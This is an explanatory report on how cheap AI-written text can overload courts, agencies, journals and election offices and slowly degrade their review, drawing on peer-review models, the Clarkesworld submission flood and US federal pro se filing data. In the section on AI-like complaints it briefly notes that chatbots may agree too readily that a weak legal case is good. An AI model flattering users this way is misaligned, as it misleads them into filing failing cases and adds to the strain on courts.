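# How courts, agencies, journals and election offices can detect gradual damage from AI-generated input

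## What is slow erosion without intent, and why is it hard to notice?

Courts, government agencies, scientific journals and election offices spend much of their time making decisions about documents that outsiders send them. A judge reads complaints and motions, an agency reads benefit claims and comments on proposed rules, and an editor reads manuscripts. Public bodies in particular have little control over how much arrives. Many are legally required to process whatever meets the formal requirements, while their staffing depends on a budget set months earlier. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, note that many services already run close to capacity, sometimes because the law requires them to keep overheads low.

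Institutions used to receive a manageable number of submissions largely because writing them took work. A homeowner contesting a tax valuation had to find the rules, assemble the papers and write a few pages of passable legal prose, and many people with a reasonable grievance gave up on the way. The *effort barrier* is the time, skill and money that writing required, which limited how much an institution received. Nobody designed it as a safeguard, but *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an implicit filter that holds participation to what human staff can read and adjudicate. Even a modest drop in effort can increase the number of submissions. Schmitz and colleagues cite Boston, where an app for requesting city services raised the number of reports by 33%, years before AI could draft the requests.

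Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have removed most of the work of writing. They have reduced the work of careful reading much less wherever a person is responsible for the decision. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) uses an economic model of scientific publishing to examine the extreme case where writing takes no effort. In that case, the share of papers that readers verify falls toward zero, and readers use a paper only if its author's reputation is above a fixed threshold.

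Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, describe the same problem in newspapers' letters pages, legislators' mail, court filings, AI conferences and hiring. In each, the difficulty of writing used to limit how much people submitted, and recipients now cannot keep up. They welcome part of the change, since the wealthy could always hire someone to write for them and AI now gives similar help to everyone else. Their essay gives examples but no figures, so it is better evidence of how widely the pattern has spread than of how much damage it does.

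### Clarkesworld, February 2023

One of the earliest clear cases was at Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that pays 12 cents a word. Its editor, Neil Clarke, bans people who submit plagiarised or machine-written work. Before October 2022 he was banning fewer than 25 people a month, according to his figures, which Fast Company Middle East reported. He banned 50 in December, just after ChatGPT appeared, and just under 120 in January. On 20 February he stopped taking submissions. By noon that day the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions after a flood* (2023), so about 42% were machine-written.

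Clarke blamed online channels that promoted ChatGPT as a way to make quick money and circulated lists of paying magazines. According to Willison's (2023) summary of Clarke's post, he observed that well-known magazines open all year seemed to suffer far more than those with short submission windows or lower pay. Clarkesworld later reopened with a screening method that Clarke does not disclose. It is still publishing, and Liptak (2026), in *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*, counts 241 issues at its twentieth anniversary this October.

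The episode shows how fast an effort barrier can fail, but it is a poor model for a court. Clarke could close submissions, as he did on 20 February, while a court must stay open. The machine-written stories were bad enough for him to recognise, and many of the people sending them were after easy money. The filings a court receives may be competent and come from people who sincerely want a judge to hear them, so there may never be a day when the problem becomes obvious.

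### What the term covers

*Slow erosion* is a gradual, unintended decline in how well an institution does its job, with no single event that marks it. An increase in volume is not erosion in itself. If an agency receives twice as many claims and decides them as carefully as before, it is hearing more people without doing its job any worse.

Unlike an attack, slow erosion needs no one to organise it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how activists coordinated a wave of public-records requests to local election offices after the 2020 US election, forcing Maricopa County in Arizona to move substantial staff time from running elections to retrieving documents. Thousands of unconnected people asking their own questions could take up the same hours, and the office would find no campaign behind them. Such strain usually appears to come from people acting in good faith. Schmitz and colleagues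 collected 84 suspected cases of AI-driven strain on government services in 11 jurisdictions, and most involve ordinary users acting honestly. Some involve cheating for personal gain, such as AI-generated medical certificates in Brazil, and a few are organised campaigns.

Staff can clear the backlog from a temporary surge in submissions once it ends, but a surge and a permanent increase look alike at first. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites the figure as a sign of rising volume, but one month of data is not enough to tell whether the increase was temporary or permanent.

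Slow erosion is harder to see than an ordinary backlog. In a backlog, the queue grows and the people in it complain, though each case may still get the same care. Slow erosion can happen without a queue, because staff under pressure to stay current can keep decisions on schedule by spending less time on each file. When nobody examines the substance any more, the result is *nominal review*. A shrinking backlog can therefore be good news or very bad news, and the backlog figure alone is not enough to tell which.

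Schmitz and colleagues distinguish *quantitative flooding*, a surge in the number of submissions that strains an institution, from *qualitative flooding*, where the strain comes from a surge in the length or complexity of each submission. They classed 60% of their cases as quantitative and 90% as qualitative, with half showing both. In German social courts, some letters ran past 4,000 pages. These percentages do not estimate how common flooding is, because the researchers collected only cases in which an official or a credible outsider had already blamed AI. They do suggest that an office that counts filings but ignores their length will miss many cases of flooding. The two kinds also need different remedies, since a cap on submissions per person does little to limit the length of each one.

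The effects of the two kinds of flooding multiply. Suppose an office receives 500 filings a month and needs two hours to read each one properly, or 1,000 hours in total. Then the number of filings rises by 25% and the reading time per filing by 20%. Either change alone would be easy to dismiss, but together they raise the total to 1,500 hours, 50% more work for the same staff.

Flooding does not always lead to erosion, since an office may hire people or redesign its forms in time. Schmitz and colleagues judge the effects so far to be moderate: overworked officials, requests for more money, and calls to relax the duty to respond. That is a reason for restraint, but they measured operational strain, and an office can show little strain while its decisions get worse.

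### Why the usual safeguards miss it

Slow erosion is hard to notice because most safeguards inspect one item at a time, and each item is lawful. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine an agency that checks public commenters' identities so strictly that nobody can pose as many people, but where everyone now drafts with AI. Officials used to treat a fluent, well-organised comment as a rough sign of how much its writer knew and cared. That sign no longer works, so officials can misjudge what the public wants even though every comment is genuine and admissible. AI companies' safety tests would not help, because a well-behaved model should produce polite, orderly letters of appeal.

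Complaints are the next safeguard, but they depend on someone knowing that a wrong has occurred. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of public disputes over AI systems, observes that people can direct their demands at a specific body when responsibility is clear, but that diffuse or cumulative harms spread over many actors appear harder to contest. The harm from hurried review is very diffuse. A claimant whose appeal got ten minutes of attention instead of forty receives a letter that looks like any other. An applicant who wins an approval that a careful reader would have refused has no reason to object. Naito adds that undetected errors often harm third parties, such as patients or users of the scientific record, who never appear before the institution.

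Inquiries usually start with a trigger, such as a missed deadline, a leaked file or a scandal, and nominal review produces none of these. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, argues that scientific institutions decay from the inside, often before anyone notices, because submissions, reviews and citations continue as usual while they serve their purpose less and less. The paper is a commentary and has no measurements of its own, and its main example, the trouble machine-learning researchers have had in reproducing one another's results, began before AI could write papers. Its argument does explain why a busy journal can look healthy. Public lists of AI incidents are also poor at catching this decay because they record events. The AI Incident Database, for example, holds Clarke's post under an entry for the magazine's closure.

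Researchers also depend on someone having noticed the change. Schmitz and colleagues started from 2,288 candidate services, and fewer than one in twenty met their criteria. The most common reason for exclusion was that no official or reputable source had publicly tied the change to AI, so they think their dataset probably undercounts affected services. They also suspect that officials recognise AI more readily in long free text than in short fields on forms, where an AI-assisted entry may look identical to any other.

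Security teams can miss damage of this kind because they are trained to look for a culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, explained why that search can fail. AI policy had sorted risks into misuse, where a person does something wrong, and accidents, where a system does. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and assume that the danger would have been much smaller if one person or system had behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added *structural risk*, in which technology changes the situation that everyone acts in, and correcting any single person or system barely reduces the danger. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but still debated account, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare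 this kind of risk to an avalanche, and suggest that asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

With slow erosion, turning away one person who uses AI to write an appeal reduces an agency's load by only one appeal. People won't hold back on their own either. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the situation to a congestion game, like the problem drivers face on a shared road. Each person does better by submitting more, but this slows the channel for everybody.

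*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), a philosophy paper, contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Her scenario includes cyberattacks and wars and concerns the end of civilisation, so it is far more severe than a court reading less carefully, and slow erosion requires no final collapse. But she also argues that when separate bodies each assess their own category of risk, damage can build up unnoticed in the gaps between them, and this applies to slow erosion too. She proposes a network of sector-level monitors that share data, much as financial regulators track risks across the banking system. Some object that cumulative effects are too complex to track. She replies that complexity is a reason for more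 targeted monitoring, though she concedes that the tools still need significant development. A single office has an easier task than a whole society because it already holds its own files and can count them.

### Baselines and indicators

When there is no event to react to, the only option left is to compare figures over time. This requires a *baseline*, the normal range of a figure, measured before the change under study. Clarke knew that he normally banned fewer than 25 people a month, so he could tell that the 50 bans in December were unusual.

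A single earlier year is rarely enough as a baseline, because many of these figures were already rising. In *A Concerning Trend*, Clarke (2023) says the growth in spam at his magazine began early in the pandemic. Lovén points out that submissions to the largest machine-learning conferences had grown several-fold over a decade, and some of the volume series that Schmitz and colleagues assembled start rising before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. An analyst who compared 2026 only with 2021 would attribute all of that growth to AI.

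A *leading indicator* changes before outcomes get worse, and a *lagging indicator* changes only afterwards. Monthly bans at Clarkesworld were a leading indicator because they had risen for two months while the magazine was still open to submissions. For a court, the average length of a filing might be one. The share of a court's decisions that higher courts reverse is a lagging indicator, since an appeal can take years and happens only if the losing side sees something worth appealing. Lagging indicators are more direct evidence of whether the decisions were right, which is what matters. Leading indicators come early enough to act on, but they are ambiguous, because longer filings may simply be better argued.

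A baseline is also much harder to obtain later. An office that starts counting today can recover page counts and dates of receipt from its archive, but not how many minutes a clerk spent on a file in 2021 if nobody recorded them.

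## How does cheap text make an institution's decisions worse?

People usually send something to an institution when they expect the benefit to be worth the trouble. For example, if a tenant could win $1,000 by appealing a decision and thinks she has a one in ten chance, the appeal is worth $100 to her on average. She will file it if she values the time and effort it takes at less than that. If a chatbot reduces the work to $20 worth, any appeal with better than a one in fifty chance is worth filing. She can therefore file weaker appeals without being any less honest or realistic about her case.

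AI can start a feedback loop by making filings easier to write. More people file, and their filings get longer. Staff hours stay roughly the same, so staff have less time to read each filing. They make more mistakes when they hurry, including letting weak filings through. Once weak filings succeed more often, people who would have held back have a reason to file, and the volume rises again.

The effort of writing also used to help sort submissions. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) call this *screening*. Authors know things about their own work that an editor does not, and a rejection wastes their time, so they keep their weaker papers away from the top journals. The editor benefits from that judgement without doing any extra work. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues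 that such filters weaken when writing takes little effort, even if authors and reviewers behave as they always did.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an office has 1,000 staff hours and receives 1,000 submissions, of which 300 are sound. Staff spend an hour on each submission and judge 90% correctly. Then AI makes writing easier, and 500 more submissions arrive, all flawed. Staff keep up by spending 40 minutes on each, and their accuracy falls to 80%.

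| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound submissions | 300 | 300 |
| Flawed submissions | 700 | 1,200 |
| Reading time for each | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 80% |
| Sound submissions accepted | 270 | 240 |
| Flawed submissions accepted | 70 | 240 |
| Sound share of acceptances | 79% | 50% |

The number of wrong decisions tripled, from 100 to 300, including 60 sound submissions that the office refused, up from 30. The office still appears to be doing well because it decided 50% more cases with the same staff and no backlog formed.

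If staff had kept their accuracy at 90%, they would have accepted 270 sound submissions and 120 flawed ones, so 69% of acceptances would have been sound. The extra flawed submissions therefore account for about 10 percentage points of the fall in that share, and hurried reading accounts for the other 19.

The effect depends heavily on how many of the new submissions are sound. Suppose the extra 500 were as good as the old ones, with 150 sound and 350 flawed. At 80% accuracy the office would accept 360 sound submissions and 210 flawed ones, so 63% of acceptances would be sound. Its decisions would still be less reliable than before, but 90 more people with a sound case would win.

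In the original version, a flawed submission's chance of success doubled from 10% to 20%. For applying to be worthwhile, someone with a weak case used to need a prize worth ten times the cost of applying, and now needs one worth only five times as much. This can attract more flawed submissions, which leave staff less time for each decision and make them less accurate. If another 500 flawed submissions followed, staff would have 30 minutes per submission. At an accuracy of 75%, they would accept 225 sound submissions and 425 flawed ones, so only about 35% of acceptances would be sound.

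The loop in this example depends on accuracy falling when reading time falls, and there is some evidence for this from patent offices. Naito cites a 2017 study by Frakes and Wasserman of patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The study covers only one kind of work and did not involve AI.

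It also suggests that the mistakes lean toward approval. Hurried patent examiners became more likely to grant applications, whereas the invented office errs equally in both directions. If hurried staff refused more often instead, they would treat sound applicants badly, but they would not reward weak applications and so would not encourage more of them.

### Nominal review

This process can end in nominal review, where the institution still makes decisions on time but doesn't examine the substance. Naito expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* is the time needed to review one properly, and *C* is the reviewer time available. An institution that stays over the limit has to leave some submissions unread or read each one less thoroughly. Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis. It does not show how quickly quality falls once an institution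 is over the limit, and a small overrun may do little damage.

Staff who stop examining the substance of submissions may approve or reject them in batches, or judge them by the applicant's reputation, institution or lawyer. These shortcuts are hard on people who go to court without a lawyer. AI may help such a person file a good case, but a hurried reader may discount it because no lawyer signed it.

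An office's error log may show nothing unusual, because it contains only the mistakes that staff catch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 files arrive and 100 contain a serious error. Staff catch 80 and miss 20. Later 2,000 files arrive with 200 serious errors, and staff have time to catch only 80 of them. The log looks the same, but staff now miss 120.

### Models of the loop

Researchers have built mathematical models of parts of the loop, mostly for scientific journals. The models work out what would happen if authors, editors and reviewers behaved in certain ways, and none of them records an institution going through the whole loop. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that field data fit the early steps, in which reviewers come under more pressure because papers are easier to write.

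Bergstrom and Gross model an elite journal with room for a fixed share of a research community's papers. Each author has one paper and an imperfect sense of how good it is. An author submits if the reward for publication (*v*) multiplied by the chance of acceptance is greater than the cost of submitting (*c*). The least confident author who still submits therefore has an acceptance chance of *c*/*v*, which is 20% if publication is worth five times the cost and 10% if it is worth ten times. Halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the reward.

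Bergstrom and Gross apply this to growing career rewards, and extending it to AI takes care. The cost in their model includes the time an author loses by not immediately publishing somewhere easier, which a chatbot does not reduce. They also hold the number and quality of papers constant, but AI lets people write more papers and may change how much work they put into each.

An editor with too many papers must ask the best reviewers to do more or turn to less accurate ones. Reviews then become noisier, so weak papers are more likely to be accepted and more authors submit them. In the model, this feedback amplifies the original increase in submissions, but the number eventually settles at a higher level. Bergstrom and Gross also argue, without a formal proof, that a one-off surge takes longer to fade when it has made reviewing less accurate. If they are right, an office could keep making worse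 decisions for some time after a surge ends.

However, more submissions and noisier reviews do not always make the journal worse. In the basic model, noisier reviewing can raise or lower the average quality of published papers. Some of the extra submissions are good papers that their authors had underrated.

The harm also depends on whether the number of places is fixed. The invented office accepted all 480 submissions that it judged sound. If it could accept only 340, as many as before the surge, and chose them at random from the 480, about 170 of those accepted would actually be sound, compared with 270 before. A flawed submission's chance of acceptance would rise to 14% instead of 20%. People would gain less by sending weak submissions, but those with sound ones would lose more.

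Courts and benefits offices usually have no fixed number of places, so they are closer to the conference in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023), which accepts every paper whose reviews meet a set standard. Less accurate reviewing increases the workload there too, because researchers with borderline papers have more reason to resubmit after a rejection.

In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) assume that random error in review scores grows as a power of the workload. They also assume that the journal accepts a fixed share of submissions, and they leave out how noisy reviews affect authors' decisions to submit. In their model, doubling the error lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%, and a moderate increase lowers it by 14%.

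Those percentages are little help in estimating how much extra work would double the error, because that depends on the power. Tang and colleagues use a power of 8, at which a 10% cut in workload would remove 57% of the error. They chose this value to illustrate the mechanism and acknowledge that the effect appears weaker in conference data. They also note that two review panels at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference disagreed about as often in a 2021 test as in an earlier one, although there were five times as many submissions.

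An institution with time to spare may benefit from more submissions. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a simulation by Tan and colleagues in which journal quality rises with the number of submissions up to a saturation point, then falls. The invented office started with no spare hours, so its decisions got worse immediately.

Decisions can also get worse without more people submitting work. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a fixed number of researchers who each choose how ambitious a project to submit. Ambitious projects used to be a useful sign of quality because weaker researchers found them hard to imitate. They become easier to imitate as research takes less effort to produce. The editor can demand still more ambitious work to tell researchers apart, but then reviewers have more to check. Past some level of technology, the amount of knowledge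 that reviewers verify stops rising and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible choices. Reviewers in this model volunteer because they expect their time to do some good, so they also start to withdraw.

In Achim's model, if the editor can see quality directly, easier production leaves the amount of verified knowledge unchanged or increases it. The damage in the model therefore comes from losing a reliable signal of quality.

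### When is AI help for reviewers enough?

AI can help staff read submissions as well as help the public write them. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) derives a condition for when this help relieves a journal's reviewers. The *net capacity gain* is the capacity that faster checks free up, plus the number of submissions that AI tools remove before a person sees them, minus the extra submissions that easier writing brings in and that still reach a person. Review gets faster or more thorough only if this gain is positive.

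In the invented office, a small rise in submissions can leave staff without enough time to review everything properly. Giving each of 1,500 submissions a full hour would take 1,500 hours. If an AI tool handles routine checks and cuts a proper review to 45 minutes, the office needs 1,125 hours, which is still more than it has. If the tool also removes 200 flawed submissions, staff need only 975 hours and can review the rest properly. But another 100 submissions that get past the tool would raise the total to 1,050 hours, and the office would be short again.

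A journal with a negative net gain can let delays grow or keep to its schedule by examining each paper less closely. A public office with strict deadlines may have only the second option.

How much software helps reviewers also depends on what it can check. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed papers from papers that are valid but unimportant. Software that checks calculations and citations can catch many of the flawed ones, but it will pass a correct paper that adds almost nothing. A benefits office might have the same trouble with appeals that are complete and correctly argued but have no legal basis. A tool would save staff time on these only if it could assess their merit.

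Bichler and Gopal assume that the total amount of human attention is fixed and that AI filters never remove a good submission. The second assumption is optimistic. A real filter will save hours but also block some sound claims, which harms the people who made them.

AI reviewers are already good enough to make a difference. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of papers from Nature family journals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, scored higher than the top-rated human reviewer on a combined measure of quality. A single AI reviewer also raised 27.1% of the points a human reviewer made, slightly more than the 25.8% raised by another human. The study still recommends using AI to complement human reviewers, not replace them.

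If people still do all the work they did before, AI reviews may improve decisions without saving any time. The organisers of AAAI-26, a major AI research conference, ran the first full-scale live trial of AI reviews. They intended the reviews as an extra source of advice, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The reviews may well catch more errors, but they add capacity in Bichler and Gopal's sense only if they let the human reviewers do less.

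Over several years, whether an institution becomes overloaded depends on how fast its workload and capacity grow. Naito shows that if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. If the workload grows by 30% a year, a one-time doubling of capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Capacity could keep pace if it grew by at least the same percentage, but Naito doubts that it can, because a person who is accountable for a decision still has to check what the AI did.

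Ma adds that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to review them one at a time. This argument is less convincing for routine checks, which software can run on every submission at little cost. It is strongest where the law or the institution's own rules require a person to decide. An office that could safely automate more of its decisions would be much better off.

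Even with more accurate AI, an institution may make more harmful decisions if volume grows faster than accuracy. Naito gives the example of an agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate. Each decision is more reliable, but the agency makes 50% more harmful approvals.

A journal can also lose the trust that makes its approval valuable. In Bichler and Gopal's model, readers trust a journal's approval less when it endorses too much poor work, and good authors then have less reason to submit. Poor work becomes a larger share of the remaining submissions, and past a certain point the journal's credibility collapses. In one of their numerical examples, however, the amount of poor work rises and then levels off, and the journal survives. The model fits journals better than courts, because a person with a legal claim often has nowhere else to take it.

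### What would break the loop

An institution can intervene at each step of the loop. It can add review capacity so that review quality does not fall as submissions increase. Bergstrom and Gross point out that most journals cannot do this by raising wages, as is usual, because their reviewers are unpaid. Paying reviewers could help keep accuracy steady, though it might put off people who review out of a sense of duty. Courts and agencies already pay their staff, but they need budget approval to add capacity.

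Editors can also reject weak papers before sending them to reviewers (*desk rejection*). In the settings that Bergstrom and Gross explore, this benefits authors, reviewers and readers at a single journal, and it works better when the editor's first impression is more accurate. It is less effective when many journals share the same reviewers. Each journal gets the full benefit of asking for another review, but tiring out the reviewers hurts all the journals, so editors desk-reject too little. A court with its own staff does not have this problem, but its duty to consider each case may limit how quickly it can dismiss one.

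Some of the workload comes from rereading the same material. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* finds that keeping track of a paper's past reviews can reduce the burden without lowering the conference's quality. In Achim's model, better information before the main review also helps, provided that submitters cannot easily manipulate that information. The editor can then focus on stronger work without relying on signals that AI has made easy to imitate.

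Fees and quotas affect the decision to submit, and *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) examines what a quota achieves beyond cutting volume. The remaining option is to make success less valuable. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that fewer people would gamble on a top journal if careers depended less on publishing there, but no journal can change that alone. A benefits office can do even less to reduce the value of a successful claim, because that value is the help the office exists to provide.

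## What do court records show so far?

Courts are a good place to look for the start of this loop. A court opens a dated file, called the *docket*, for every case, and each motion, reply, order or hearing notice added to it is a *docket entry*. The records also show whether a party had a lawyer and how the case ended, so researchers can compare recent cases with those from long before ChatGPT.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), the largest study so far, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, along with 46 million docket entries. It excluded prisoners' petitions and mass litigation, such as thousands of linked claims over one product. It focused on people who go to court without a lawyer, known as *self-represented* or *pro se* litigants, because a tool that drafts legal documents should help them most.

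People represented themselves in about 11% of cases from fiscal 2005 to 2022, and in 16.8% in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. These cases averaged 23,210 a year before AI, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, while cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896.

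A chatbot can add to these figures in two ways. Someone who would never have sued may now do so, or someone who would have hired a lawyer may go without one. Only the first gives the court an extra case. Lawyers filed about as many cases as before, so Shah and Levy's figures suggest that most of the growth came from extra cases.

Shah and Levy divided 86 case types into "simple" and "complex" groups according to how often people had represented themselves before AI. The simple group includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the complex group includes patents and product liability. After 2022, the self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one, as one would expect if AI mainly helps with writing. A civil rights complaint is largely a clear account of what happened, and the federal courts publish a form for it, while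 a patent suit needs expert witnesses and months of exchanging evidence.

In Vermont, people without lawyers used to file about 45 federal cases a year. In fiscal 2024 they filed 1,121. Nearly all the new plaintiffs wanted a judge to order the US immigration service to decide an application it had delayed. Applicants had been sharing instructions online, and one guide on Reddit recommended drafting the papers with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check them. They chose Vermont because its court was small and fast. These people had real grievances, and both AI and the agency's delays contributed to the surge. Vermont is too small to explain the national trend, since leaving it out lowers the national share by less than half a percentage point.

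### Steady outcomes, busier cases

Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases from 2023 to 2025 ended about as quickly as those from 2015 to 2019. They compared the share of cases that ended within 180 days, leaving out cases too recent to have had that long. If the courts were struggling, one might expect cases to take longer.

The mix of outcomes also changed little. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, and clear losses for the self-represented side fell from 19% to 13%. Clear wins stayed below 1%. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says they are still "very, very, very rare".

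The dockets changed much more. Before AI, a self-represented case averaged 16.9 docket entries in its first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, the average was 23.3, or 38% more. The total number of such entries per court rose by 158%. Together, these increases imply that the number of self-represented cases per court grew by about 87%. The growth in cases multiplied the growth in entries per case, as described earlier for flooding in number and length.

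The extra entries were almost entirely in simple cases, where the average rose from 16.4 to 24.3. In complex cases, it rose from 19.0 to 19.2. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers also use AI to draft. Self-represented entries per court were up 64% on average over the whole period since late 2022, and most of that increase came in 2025.

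These cases were producing more than two and a half times as many docket entries, but an administrator who watched only the speed and outcomes of cases would have noticed almost nothing. Congress sets the number of federal judges and has barely raised it in decades, so existing judges and clerks had to handle the extra entries. They may have worked longer hours, or they may have spent less time on each document, which is how nominal review would begin. Many of the new entries may also be trivial, since a one-line scheduling notice counts as much as a forty-page motion. The docket doesn't record how long anyone spent reading, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

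The steady mix of outcomes is ambiguous for a similar reason. It may mean that the new cases are about as strong as the old ones, as Shah and Levy infer. But the percentages could also stay the same if the new cases were weaker and judges, working more hurriedly, let enough of the weak ones through. Someone would have to reread a sample of the files to find out which happened.

These results also come from federal court, where it is unusually hard to file a case. The filing fee is $405, about double the median in state courts, and a complaint has to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state and local courts, which handle over 90% of US civil litigation, but they have not yet measured it.

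### Do the AI-written complaints do worse?

Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025 and found much the same increase. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. Their share had been rising by 0.08 percentage points a year, then began to rise by about 3 points a year. It did not clearly jump at the release, and the faster growth seems to reflect people gradually learning what the tool can do.

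Fewer than half of the additional self-represented cases appear to come from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases per quarter than before, while lawyers filed 1,017 fewer. Even if all the cases missing from the lawyers' total had been filed without a lawyer instead, they would account for only 45% of the increase. The true share is probably lower, because in one of the fastest-growing categories, lawyers' filings began to decline before ChatGPT was released.

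Cohen-Sasson also looked at the complaints themselves, so outcomes can be compared within the same period. The study covers 12,842 complaints in civil rights and a broad category called "other statutory" cases. It classifies a complaint as AI-like if it combines unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words typical of chatbot writing. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so the flagged group includes complaints written without AI.

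Among complaints not written on a court form, the flagged ones looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But they did worse in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Nearly 48% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the others. Plaintiffs rarely won in either group, and the difference in win rates was too small to be meaningful.

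This is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes barely changed, because flagged complaints made up only about 18% of the finished cases in this comparison. A dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in that group raises the overall rate by 1.3 points, which is easy to miss in a national total. An average over all cases can therefore hide a decline in one part of the docket for some time.

The study cannot show whether AI makes complaints worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are good at legal-sounding prose but less good at the specific facts that federal judges look for. Alternatively, people may now be filing weak cases they would once have dropped, sometimes because a chatbot agreed too readily that they had a good one. AI may then have improved complaints that would have failed anyway. In the study's sample, 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared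 earlier, compared with 70% of the others, so habitual litigants are unlikely to be the main source.

### Did AI cause the rise?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy blamed AI for a rise in filings that may have other causes. It points out that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while American household debt was growing. That debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more low-income borrowers were falling behind on their payments, which left them less able to pay for a lawyer.

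According to the reply, Shah and Levy's data show that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, around the time of the financial crisis, and that their share of the docket rose from 10% to 14%. That increase is not much smaller than the one now linked to AI, but the long-run average of 11% obscures it. In nearly half of the districts that Shah and Levy list, the busiest year before AI fell between 2008 and 2013.

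The reply also gives economic hardship as a possible explanation for the growth in simple cases. Foreclosure and consumer credit cases affect people with little money, while patent holders and investors can usually afford lawyers. Hardship would therefore produce the same split between simple and complex cases as a writing tool would, so the split is not evidence for one over the other.

The federal government's retreat from enforcement may also have contributed. The largest annual increase came in 2025, when the government was withdrawing from much of that work. By that October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, had dismissed or scaled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had stopped bringing new cases and lost 70% of its lawyers. If agencies no longer sue on behalf of people who have been cheated or discriminated against,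 more of those people have to sue for themselves. Civil rights is one of the categories that grew most.

Shah and Levy's yearly figures can be used to check the timing. The series below comes from a case-level database and is a few percentage points higher than the series that produced the 16.8% figure.

| Fiscal year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
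| Self-represented share | 14.1% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 14.9% | 17.1% | 19.9% |

As Georgetown Law points out, the share was already rising before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But that rise only returned it to its pre-pandemic level of 2019. Over the next three years, the share climbed almost 6 points above that level. Recovery from the pandemic can explain the rise up to 2022, but very little of the later increase.

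The debt argument fits poorly with who is filing. People who fall behind on a credit card usually end up as defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship can also create plaintiffs, such as a homeowner who sues to stop a foreclosure. But if it were the main cause, more of the new plaintiffs would probably ask the court to waive the filing fee because they cannot afford it. Cohen-Sasson found that the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Applied to the quarterly counts, those rates imply about 31% more cases with a waiver and 72% more without one, so poorer plaintiffs account for a minority of the increase.

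The retreat from enforcement fits the timing better, but only for the last year. Fiscal 2025 had 18,280 more cases than the old average, and about 10,000 of that increase came in that year. The new administration took office in January 2025, so its policies could explain some of those 10,000 cases but none of the earlier growth.

Some evidence points more directly to AI. An AI detector flagged 18% of the complaints that Shah and Levy sampled from early 2026, and Stanford researchers found signs of AI in over a third of this year's non-debt civil suits in two California counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Debt also would not obviously increase the paperwork in each case, especially when both sides have lawyers.

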